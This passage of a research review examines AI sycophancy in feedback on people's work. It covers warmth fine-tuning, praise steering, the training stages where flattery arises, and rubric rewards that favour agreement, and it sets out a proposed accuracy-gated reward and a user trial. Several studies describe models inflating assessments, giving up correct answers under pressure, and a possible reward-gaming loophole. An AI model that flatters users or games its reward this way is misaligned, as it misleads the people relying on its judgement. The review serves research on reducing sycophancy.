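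Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the earlier experiment needed another control, a model trained on the same conversations with their original tone. Fine-tuning itself can make a model forget things, especially when the training conversations look nothing like the tests. Shi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on each of three versions. One version kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one matched the tone to the subject.

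The models trained on the original replies got worse too. Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 0.39 to 0.25, while the warm version scored 0.41. DeepSeek's fell from 0.82 to 0.55 with the original replies and to 0.59 with the warm ones. Across 30 comparisons, excluding the empathy test, models trained on warm replies did better than the same models trained on original replies in 16, worse in 11 and equally well in 3. These results are hard to explain if warmth caused most of the decline.

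But the cold control is evidence that the data alone isn't to blame, and the two results may be compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control on Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o, which are much larger than the models Shi and colleagues used. Small models may forget more easily, as the smallest Llama did on the knowledge test. The original replies may also have been poor training material, because they came from older versions of ChatGPT. If rewriting a reply improves it as well as changing its tone, the cold version is the fairer comparison, because its replies were rewritten too.

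Shi and colleagues then tried to avoid the forgetting by building a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. They again made one version that was warm throughout and one that matched the tone to the situation. In the matched version, replies were direct for mathematics and logic, professional for medical and safety questions, warm for people who needed emotional support, and firm for users who pressed for agreement.

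Most of the damage disappeared, even with uniform warmth. Llama lost only 0.01 on mathematics and nothing on common misconceptions. The exception was belief honesty. This measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally, and whether its stated belief is true.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| ChatGPT conversations, original replies | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
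| ChatGPT conversations, all warm | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| ChatGPT conversations, matched tone | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Examples like the tests, all warm | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Examples like the tests, matched tone | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

When the models were trained on the examples chosen to prevent forgetting, uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three and nearly halved it in Llama. Matched tone did better than uniform warmth in every column. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that warmth isn't to blame. No version of this smaller set used a neutral tone throughout, so the examples themselves could explain part of the drop, but they can't easily explain why honesty fell further with uniform warmth than with matched tone.

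Matched tone also has drawbacks. It lowered Llama's score on a programming test from 0.43 to 0.32 and made replies less empathetic than uniform warmth did. Some of its advantage may come from what the replies say rather than their tone, since the model can learn to disagree from firm replies to users who want agreement. Even so, on a separate sycophancy test, Llama resisted agreeing with the user in only 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

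The evidence on prompts is similarly mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of fine-tuning for it, the drop in accuracy was smaller and less consistent. Shi and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time cut its general-knowledge score from 0.73 to 0.62, while asking for warmth about feelings and directness about facts gave the best score of any prompt they tried. But even with their best prompt, GPT-4o-mini agreed with users 89% of the time on the sycophancy test.

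Emotional remarks improved some answers and worsened others. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions. Belief honesty improved in all six models, but medical reasoning got worse in five. The original Llama's score on medical questions fell from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because it sometimes sent people to a crisis service instead of answering. An assistant could make a similar mistake with a student who says they feel stupid, by offering comfort without assessing their essay.

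Training a model to be warm probably does make it less accurate, especially when a user is pressing for agreement, but fine-tuning on unsuitable data can reduce accuracy more. Both teams mostly used questions with known answers, and neither tested feedback on people's work. A model can add a kind remark to a factual answer and still say that Paris is the capital of France. Warmth might reduce accuracy more in feedback on an essay, because the kind remark and the judgement are often the same sentence.

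A designer who already has a separate marker can train only the model that writes to the student for warmth and leave the marker's model unchanged. The warmth training would then not affect the locked score, but it might still distort the message, so the message would still need checking with readers.

### Turning praise down inside the model

A developer could try to change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering the numbers it computes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test whether flattery and false agreement have the same source.

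As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers collected activations from replies that praised the user and from replies that didn't, averaged each group, and subtracted:

praise direction = average activation with praise − average activation without praise

Adding this direction to the model's activations as it writes should produce more praise, and subtracting it should produce less. This is known as steering:

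new activation = old activation + α × praise direction

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α reduces praise.

If activations had only two numbers, and replies with praise averaged (3, 1) while replies without it averaged (1, 1), subtracting the second average from the first would give a praise direction of (2, 0). If the same subtraction gave (0, 2) for agreement, adding the praise direction would change only the first number. The two directions would be at right angles, so a developer could adjust one without changing the other.

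Real activations have thousands of numbers, but Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly this pattern. The praise direction was almost at right angles to the directions for false agreement and for correct agreement in every layer. In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, steering along the praise direction changed how often praise appeared by an average of 9.3 percentage points, and changed either kind of agreement by no more than 0.4 points on average. The separation was less clean in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, where praise changed by 38.8 points and agreement by up to 7.9.

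This is good evidence that removing one kind of sycophancy won't necessarily remove the other. It is also encouraging for anyone who wants to remove flattery without making a model argumentative.

It doesn't solve the problem of the essay, because the praise in the experiments was easy to separate from the answer. Most of the questions were simple, such as 18 − 12, and the praise was a remark about the user, such as "You are fantastic". Deleting the remark leaves the answer unchanged. When a user asks for an assessment of an essay, "This is persuasive" is all or part of the answer, and its accuracy depends on the essay.

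Vennemeyer and colleagues also didn't distinguish deserved praise from flattery. Turning down their praise direction might remove "You're a gifted writer", but it might also remove "Your grammar earns full marks", which is true. Assessments of strong essays would lose the most accuracy, since an accurate assessment of a strong essay is largely praise. A developer would need a direction for praise that exceeds what the work deserves. Finding one would require pairs of replies to the same work, one accurate and one inflated, and it might not separate as neatly as the direction for praise in general.

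### Where in training sycophancy arises

Most of the experts in Ye and colleagues' survey blamed sycophancy mainly on preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this explanation on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training.

Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on models at each stage of training: learning to predict text, learning from example replies, and then preference training. After learning from example replies, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

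The pattern is clearest on ELEPHANT, a test of how models respond to people asking for advice or describing conflicts:

| Model | After learning to predict text | After example replies | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

ELEPHANT counts emotional validation as sycophancy, so a model that learns to say "That sounds hard" scores worse even if its advice is sound. Part of the jump in these percentages may therefore be ordinary politeness. On a test of whether models abandon a correct answer when a user objects, the example replies lowered sycophancy in all three models, from 59–78% after the first stage to 51–61%. The examples therefore hadn't created the sycophancy that remained.

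Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data, using a sycophancy direction found by much the same subtraction as the praise direction. In all three models, the four datasets that matched this direction most strongly were sets of example replies. Replies that people or models had preferred also matched it more than rejected ones, so preference data pushes towards sycophancy too. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many example replies as preference pairs.

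The study doesn't completely rule out human preferences as a source of flattery. Larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example replies, so a small model could inherit a tendency to flatter that began with human raters. The results also may not apply to the much larger models most people use. And a later training stage can still increase agreement with users' opinions. OLMo 3's biggest increase, 11.7 points, came from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which has no obvious connection with pleasing people.

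Preference data seems to favor agreeable replies less than its reputation suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three public collections of human choices. In two of them, the preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, Community Alignment, which drew on people in five countries, the margin was only 1.5 points. The two replies were most often equally agreeable, and some of the largest margins came from cases where the user was right.

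How a company collects the choices seems to matter a lot. When users made invalid moral claims, people on the website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company could therefore reduce the pressure to flatter by choosing its raters and instructions carefully.

These findings fit Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis, in which preference training amplifies whatever tendency a model already has. So a developer who wants a model to give honest feedback should start with the example replies it learns from.

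For essays, the training examples could come in matched sets. The same essay would appear with a proud note from the student, a sad note and no note, and each reply would give the same mark and point out the same faults but respond differently to the student. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They say it is an open question whether this would work, and no one has tested either approach on feedback.

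### Rewards that can't buy warmth with error

Reinforcement learning may undo what a model learned from good examples if the reward favours flattery. Companies increasingly use a language model with a written rubric to judge responses, and even a rubric that looks harmless can reward flattery.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views" and penalised ones that "challenge the user's position". The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong about the facts.

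They then trained a small Llama model with a rubric for each of 20 values, and again with a rubric for the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models that had learned the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those that had learned its opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 pairs and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The difference also grew steadily, from 0.3 points after ten steps, so longer training might widen it further.

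The result means that a judge who confuses supporting a person with endorsing their opinion will teach the model to do the same. It may not extend to every kind of reward for kindness, because the researchers had picked these values for seeming likely to cause trouble, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions. In a preliminary experiment by Shi and colleagues, rewarding a single model mainly for empathy made it more empathetic but weakened its factual recall and belief honesty.

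The obvious remedy is to reward accuracy as well. Suppose two people have marked the essay without seeing the student's note and agreed on a 4. During training, the model writes a message, and several readers who haven't seen the essay guess the mark from it. Using their average guess counts a buried score as an error, even when the stated number is right:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the guess and the reference mark ÷ 10)

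A separate judge scores tone from 0 to 1 without seeing the essay or its mark. The simplest reward adds the two together:

reward = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × tone

A weighted sum like this can favour the wrong message, as these invented scores show:

| Message | Readers' guess | Accuracy | Tone | Weighted sum | Reward with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and honest | 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
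| Kind and honest | 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Flattering | 6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The flattering message gets the higher reward even though accuracy has the larger weight. Compared with the kind and honest message, it loses 0.12 for two points of error but gains 0.16 for its extra tone. Training exaggerates small differences like this 0.04 lead. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, with a training strength β of 50, the lead would multiply the odds of the flattering message over the honest one by about 7.

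Giving accuracy more weight helps only partly. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for tone, the kind and honest message scores highest, at 0.92. But the flattering message and the blunt one both score 0.84, so training doesn't favor honesty in a model that hasn't yet learned to combine it with kindness.

A gate removes the trade by letting tone count only when the assessment is accurate enough:

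reward = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × tone, if the guess is within 0.75 of the reference mark

reward = 0.6 × accuracy, if it isn't

The flattering message now earns 0.48, less than the blunt one. The model can still earn more by being kinder, but only once its message conveys the mark. When every attempt fails the gate, the accuracy term still pushes the model toward accuracy.

The gate also has a loophole. A message that leads readers to guess 4.7 passes, and if the extra flattery raises its tone score to 0.75, it earns 0.86, more than the honest message's 0.84. A model could learn to make every essay sound 0.7 points better than it is. The developer should therefore also average the signed errors over many essays and withhold the credit for tone if the average drifts upwards.

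The training essays need to range from very weak to very strong, with proud, sad and neutral notes spread evenly across that range. If most essays deserved about a 6, a model could pass by making everything sound like a 6. If the proud notes came mainly with good essays, it could learn that proud students deserve high marks. The readers also need to change from time to time so that the model can't tailor its wording to them.

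The tone rubric should reward acknowledging the student's feelings, offering help and explaining faults without contempt. It should give no credit for praising the essay or agreeing with the student, since the accuracy score already covers whether praise is deserved. Rewarding either would repeat the mistake in the supportiveness rubric.

All of this is still a proposal, because none of these studies trained a model with an accuracy gate. The experiments do support the worry behind it, that rewarding supportiveness or empathy can make a model less honest. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly but don't specify how, and a plain weighted sum would fit their suggestion. The gate also depends on marks from people, which are expensive to collect. People's marks differ by nearly a point on a ten-point scale, so the gate could withhold credit from messages that were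 right.

A fair trial would train three copies of the same model, one with no reward for tone, one with the weighted sum and one with the gate, then compare their assessment shifts and reading gaps on essays none of them had seen. The test should include students who say they are sad, because warmth did the most harm in such cases in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. It should also include strong essays, because a model trained to avoid flattery may grade them too low.

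## Showing users the split and testing its effects

Students can misread or skip either the assessment or the encouragement, so a designer has to decide how to present both, even with a locked score and a well-trained model. There are at least five ways to do this, but researchers have tested few of them on people showing an assistant their own work.

### Five ways to show the split

The simplest way to show the split is to put the score first, then the reasons, then the support. The student will see the 4 but may take in little else, like the children in Butler's experiment who got a grade with their comment. The student might also take the 4 as a final grade, so the reply should make clear that it applies to a draft.

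Another option is to show two labelled panels, one for the assessment and one for encouragement, which works much like showing two agents without faces. Any praise in the encouragement panel would give the student a second, conflicting assessment. Even without praise, the student may read only the encouragement panel, especially on a phone if the assessment is further down the screen. Keeping the score visible above both panels would help.

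The assistant could also ask "Would you like an assessment, or help to keep going?" This lets students choose what they want at that moment, but those who most need to hear about the missing evidence may be the ones who choose encouragement. They may then assume the assistant read the essay and found nothing seriously wrong. If a student chooses encouragement, the assistant should say that it hasn't assessed the essay.

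A mode or personality setting lets the user choose once for every conversation. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT users could pick a style such as Friendly, Candid or Professional, and separately ask for more or less warmth and enthusiasm. A student can't tell from the names whether these settings affect marks. They might expect a lower mark under Candid than under Friendly, or the same mark explained in different words. They may also have forgotten that they chose Friendly months ago for chatting about films. A designer can check whether the settings affect marks by having the assistant mark the same essays under each one and treating any difference as a shift in assessment.

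Settings can also fail to do what the user wants. One participant in an experiment by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (*Invisible Saboteurs*, 2025) recalled telling ChatGPT to put honesty ahead of validation. The instruction didn't work, and the participant concluded that such models "seem deeply programmed to validate".

Finally, an assistant can offer support straight away and assess the work only when the user asks. This suits someone halfway through a first draft, who may not want a mark yet. But they can put off asking until the essay is due, and a week of friendly messages may leave them thinking the essay is going well. Reminding them before the deadline that nobody has assessed it would reduce that risk.

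### FeedQUAC's Mentor, Cheerleader and Critic

*FeedQUAC* (Long, Wannamaker and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype for people who design 3D objects on a computer. It lets users choose a personality and request feedback, and it appears as a small duck in the corner of the screen. One keyboard shortcut produces a few supportive emojis, and another produces a short spoken review. Users can also have the reviews arrive on a timer.

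The duck has eight personas, and three of them differ mainly in how positive they are. The Mentor is prompted to combine empathy with direct feedback. The Cheerleader is prompted to be energetic and encouraging, "often avoiding or downplaying criticism". The Critic is prompted to comment bluntly on flaws and is told that praise is unnecessary.

These prompts change the assessment as well as the tone. If FeedQUAC reviewed essays, a student who switched from the Critic to the Cheerleader might stop hearing about missing evidence. A safer version would give all three personas the same fixed list of faults and let them differ only in how they describe them.

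Eight experienced designers tried FeedQUAC on their own projects in 2024, most for about 25 minutes. They received 106 reviews, including 31 from the Critic and 14 from the Mentor. It is encouraging that they chose blunt criticism so often when it was easy to get, but they requested only 11 of the Critic's reviews by hand. The rest arrived on the timer after they had selected the Critic. Novelty may also explain some of the appeal, since one designer particularly enjoyed the Critic's sarcasm and strong British accent.

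Two of the eight never asked for a review. One of the two also missed a timed spoken review because they were concentrating on a pattern. An assistant that waits for a request could leave such people without any assessment, and one that interrupts them may not get their attention.

All eight designers found FeedQUAC's feedback low-stakes, while only three said the same of feedback from people. One explained that the AI has no power over them. Six said that FeedQUAC made them feel more confident and comfortable about their designs, but Long and colleagues didn't measure whether the designs justified that confidence.

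Every designer also got at least one comment that belonged to a later stage, such as advice on manufacturing for an early prototype. So when a student does ask for an assessment, the assistant should find out what they want assessed, because comments on grammar aren't much use to someone who is still choosing a claim.

### Encouragement first, answers later

Giving support before the assessment may have a drawback. *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 199 American college students who were learning when pictures help people understand a text. The students answered 13 questions, and GPT-5 commented on each answer.

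One group got feedback in stages. After a first attempt, students got encouragement, hints and comments on their strengths, but not the correct answer. Students who were still struggling then got the answer with an explanation. The other group got the answer and explanation every time.

| | Layered feedback | Answer straight away |
|---|---|---|
| How encouraging it felt (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 3.95 |
| How independent students felt (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.32 |
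| Mental effort (1 to 9) | 6.84 | 6.17 |
| Questions that took three or more attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Final test, out of 20, adjusted for the first test | 10.40 | 11.24 |

Students who received layered feedback felt more encouraged but learned less, by about a third of a standard deviation, so a designer who looked only at how students felt would have picked the version that taught them less.

The first layer withheld the answer as well as encouraging students, so the encouragement may not have caused the harm. Students who felt more encouraged did slightly better on the final test, but they filled in the questionnaire after the test, so doing well may have made them feel encouraged. A better trial would give both groups the answer immediately and encourage only one.

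The trial is a better argument against delaying information than against kindness. For the student with the essay, the equivalent of the first layer would be "You're on the right track, have another look at your evidence". The student would see the 4 and the reasons for it only after another attempt, and might well spend that attempt fixing the wrong thing.

### Four personalities for one model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested what happens when people use assistants that differ in how much they flatter. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing only the system prompt:

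- The objective version had to put accuracy ahead of agreement, hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it, and stay respectful.
- The baseline version had no added instructions.
- The soft-sycophantic version had to affirm the user before gently raising any concern.
- The hard-sycophantic version had to agree with the user even when it had doubts, and never tell them they were wrong.

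They first ran the four versions through published tests. On one survey of opinions, the objective version's answers matched the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, close to the 50% that would show no bias, compared with 71.7% for the baseline and 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic version. The table gives some other results, in percent.

| Test | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
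| Validates the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Avoids disagreeing directly | 54.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Finds both sides of the same conflict blameless | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| Gives more positive feedback if the user likes the work | 65.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 90.4 |
| Gives more positive feedback if the user wrote the work | 64.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
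| General knowledge, with no pressure | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Correct after a user repeatedly argues for a wrong answer | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |

The four versions scored about the same on an ordinary knowledge test, but the hard-sycophantic one gave up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure. A personality setting can evidently make a model unreliable without affecting its test score.

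The two rows on feedback are the most relevant to the essay. They leave out ties, so 50% would mean that the user's remark made no difference. The baseline was as easily swayed as the versions told to flatter, which suggests that the ordinary model already overpraises work about as readily as it can. When the user liked the work, even the version told to be objective was nearly twice as likely to become more positive as to become less positive. Telling the model to be objective therefore reduces the problem but doesn't replace hiding the student's note from the marker.

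### What people thought of the objective assistant

In the first of two user studies, 200 people used one of the four versions to discuss content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the assistant from 1 to 5.

The objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After adjustments for the topic and people's initial views, its ratings for respect and satisfaction were significantly lower than those of each of the other three versions, and its trust rating was significantly lower than the baseline's. Its scores were still on the favourable side of neutral. People didn't like the flattering versions any better than the baseline, so a company apparently gains little approval by making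 an already agreeable assistant more agreeable.

In the second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, got feedback from the assistant at least twice, and revised the draft themselves because the assistant wasn't allowed to rewrite it. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version of the assistant had helped.

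| | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussions after which people changed their opinion rating | 36.1% | 37.7% | 35.7% | 38.9% |
| Discussions after which people were less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| Average gain in the email's mark, out of 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Average words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 |

Final writing quality didn't differ significantly between the four groups. People who used the objective version added more words than those who used the soft-sycophantic one, but longer emails weren't detectably better.

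This is only weak evidence that flattery is harmless to writing. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the study could reliably detect differences of about 0.2 points or more. The average email improved by only 0.3 points, so the study could have missed an assistant that was considerably less helpful than the others. Most of the writers also rated their English as advanced, and a complaint about headphones contains less to criticise than an essay whose claim changes halfway through.

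Naveed and Fain report ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust only for the discussions. So the study doesn't show that people resent an objective assistant when it comments on their own writing, which is the case that matters most for designing essay feedback.

### Dislike of the tone or dislike of the judgement

People may have given these ratings because they don't like to hear that they are wrong, or because the objective version sounded different. It was prompted to "skip unnecessary praise and filler" and to stop once it had made its point, while both sycophantic versions were prompted to be warm. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

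For the essay, tone and judgement can combine in four ways:

| | Accurate judgement | Inflated judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | "This earns 4. It makes sense to be attached to it, and I can help you find evidence." | "This earns 8, and your weekend really shows!" |
| Plain tone | "4 out of 10. The only evidence is one anecdote." | "8 out of 10. The argument is persuasive." |

The objective version is closest to the plain, accurate reply, and the hard-sycophantic version is closest to the warm, inflated one. The 0.8-point gap in their respect ratings could come from the tone, the judgement, or both. The soft-sycophantic version doesn't show which, because its prompt told it to move towards the user's view whenever the user pushed back, so it wasn't both warm and accurate.

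The explanation matters to a designer because a warm and accurate reply should win back most of the lost approval if people dislike the tone. If they dislike the judgement, no wording will help much, and the designer has to decide how much approval to give up. An experiment with all four kinds of reply would show which explanation is right, but Naveed and Fain tested nothing like the warm, accurate one.

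Another study, of advice on personal conflicts, gives a partial answer, about what people come to believe rather than what they like. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that making the delivery of the replies more neutral while keeping their content the same "made no difference". According to Fortune (2026), Lee concluded that what matters is what the AI tells you about your actions. If the same is true of essays, giving an inflated assessment in a more neutral tone won't make the student any more likely to revise.

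### People who were told they were right

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an assistant that was either sycophantic or not.

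People who got the sycophantic reply in the imagined dispute rated themselves about 2 points higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also 1.45 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. In the live conversations, the differences were 1.04 points for being in the right and 0.49 points for willingness to repair the relationship. Yet in both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

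By the time Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, it had grown to three experiments with 2,405 people. Fortune (2026) reports that people rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies as about equally objective, so many may not have realised that an assistant was flattering them.

Neither experiment in the preprint had a group without an assistant, so some of the difference may be because the critical assistant made people more apologetic. The researchers measured what people intended to do but didn't check whether they apologised. Still, deciding whether to repair a relationship is a little like deciding whether to revise an essay, because people have to accept that something is wrong before they will fix it.

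### Novices who didn't notice the flattery

Bo and colleagues used a task with a measurable result, asking 24 students who were fairly new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted mistakes. Each student spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program, using a sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Both chatbots received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the sycophantic one had instructions to go along with them.

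Students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on them about equally often, but the sycophantic one led them to spend far more time following bad advice.

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, 17 of the 24 didn't describe any difference related to sycophancy. Several thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it worse questions.

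A chatbot correctly told one student that a program was overfitting, which means learning its examples too closely to handle new ones. The student didn't believe it, so they ignored the suggested fix and rated the chatbot as less reliable.

The difference probably overstates the danger of ordinary assistants, because the researchers built one chatbot to support mistakes and helped the other to spot them. The study is also small, but each student tried both chatbots, and a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.003).

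The students disagreed about tone. One would "rather have the chatbot be rude" than agreeable, because agreement made its answers harder to trust. Two others said a friendly tone encouraged them to ask questions. This disagreement is a reason to let users choose the tone, as long as their choice doesn't change the assessment.

### True examples that mislead

An assistant can mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) explain how with a guessing game in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Players see 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Many guess "even numbers going up by two", but the real rule is "all even numbers".

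Suppose only 20 of the possible sequences fit the player's rule, while 100 fit the real one, including those 20. The player thinks the two rules are equally likely. If the assistant offers 8, 10, 12 and the player assumes it was picked at random, that sequence is five times as likely under the narrow rule (1 in 20) as under the broad one (1 in 100). A perfectly logical player should then be 83% sure of the wrong rule, and a second example like it should make them 96% sure. If the assistant had actually picked at random from all 100 sequences, the first example would have ruled out the player's guess four times out of five.

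These numbers are invented, but Batista and Griffiths prove the general point. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ what the player has seen already, and d₁ a new example that the assistant chooses to fit the player's current guess. Averaged over many players whose guesses follow their beliefs,

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

So each player grows surer of their own guess, but the group as a whole gets no closer to the truth. This happens even to players who aren't vain or biased, as long as they don't know how the assistant picks its examples.

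The researchers then had 557 people play three rounds with versions of GPT-5.1. Each person stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right.

| How the assistant chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

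With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 did about as badly as when it was told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version was told to praise the player's thinking enthusiastically but was given no instructions about examples. Of its players, 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more than compliments, although the difference between 11.8% and 5.9% could be chance.

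This complicates the use of true, specific praise as encouragement. Suppose an assistant praises the essay's correct grammar, clear opening and lively description of the traffic jam. Each remark may be accurate, but a student who takes them as a fair sample will think the essay is good. The reply should therefore make clear that the encouragement panel lists the essay's strengths and isn't a summary. An essay differs from a number puzzle, though, and a student who also sees the 4 has other evidence to go on.

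In the experiment, 16% of people who saw random examples didn't give a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the assistant confirmed. More of the first group may have left because finding out they were wrong discouraged them. If so, a trial that analyses only the people who finish could miss the main harm of blunt feedback.

### Why satisfaction can't be the main outcome

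In these studies, users' satisfaction either did not reflect the harm or was higher where the harm occurred. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the assistant that made them less willing to apologise. Bo and colleagues' students found a useless chatbot as helpful as a useful one, and Cao and colleagues' students felt more encouraged by the feedback they learned less from.

A satisfaction rating, like a thumbs-up, depends on how welcome the news is, so a trial that used it as the main outcome would favor the inflated score.

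Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because people stop using an assistant they dislike. A good trial would measure it twice, once just after the reply and again when the student has seen an independent mark.

### A trial of four replies

Nobody seems to have tested whether splitting encouragement from assessment helps people with their own essays. A trial could assign students at random to one of four groups:

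| Group | What the student sees |
|---|---|
| Mixed message | An ordinary assistant's reply to the essay, the rubric and a note about how the student feels |
| Honest warm message | The locked score, the reasons, a next step and some encouragement, in one message |
| Separate panels | Exactly the same sentences, with the assessment in one panel and the encouragement in another |
| Assessment alone | The same score, reasons and next step, with no encouragement |

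The last three groups would use the score-first pipeline, so their assessments would be identical. The encouragement would consist of validation, an offer of help and, only if this is true, a statement that the faults can be fixed. That statement is similar to wise feedback.

The three most important comparisons all involve the honest warm message. Comparing it with the mixed message tests whether fixing the score first improves on ordinary practice. Comparing it with the panels tests whether showing the split adds anything once the assessment is honest, and comparing it with the assessment alone tests whether encouragement is worth including.

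Each student would write an essay without AI, add a note about how they feel about it, and guess its mark. Two trained markers would score the essay without seeing the note or knowing the student's group. After reading the assistant's reply, the student would guess the markers' score, with a small payment for getting close. Some would just repeat the number in the reply, which is fine because it shows they noticed and believed it. A student who reads "4" and still guesses 7 either didn't notice the mark or decided not to believe it.

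The main outcome would be the difference between the student's guess and the blind score. As with the reading gap, the researchers should also report the direction of the errors at each level of quality, so that a format that leads students to underestimate their work isn't mistaken for an accurate one.

Students would then have a week to revise if they wanted to. Markers would count a new draft as a revision only if it dealt with at least one of the faults the first markers identified, so changing two commas wouldn't qualify. They would also score the new draft. Students who didn't revise would keep their original mark and stay in the analysis, because leaving them out would make a format look better than it is if it discouraged all but the keenest students from revising.

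The trial should measure persistence separately, for example by whether the student works on the essay again. It should use essays that a student can realistically improve in a week, so that giving up is rarely the sensible choice.

Two weeks later, everyone would write an essay on another topic without an assistant, to show whether the feedback taught them anything they could use alone. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* gives some reason to check. In its survey, learners who saw their AI as sycophantic also reported more dependence on it and less autonomy, though a survey can't show which causes which.

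At the end, the researchers would give every student the blind marks and explain which format they had seen. They should do this before students hand in their essays for a real grade, because the mixed message may have led some of them to think a weak essay was ready.

### How many people the trial needs

Bo and colleagues could run their study with 24 students because each one used both chatbots. Here, a student who had seen the separate panels would read the next mixed message more suspiciously, so each student can see only one format and the trial has to be much larger.

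With three planned comparisons, a common precaution is to divide the usual 5% risk of a false alarm by three. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is then

people per group ≈ 20.9 × (spread ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

The spread is the standard deviation of the outcome within a group. Suppose the distance between students' guesses and the blind scores has a spread of 2 points. A difference of 0.75 points is worth detecting, since that is about how far apart two human markers tend to be. Then

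20.9 × (2 ÷ 0.75)² ≈ 149 people per group

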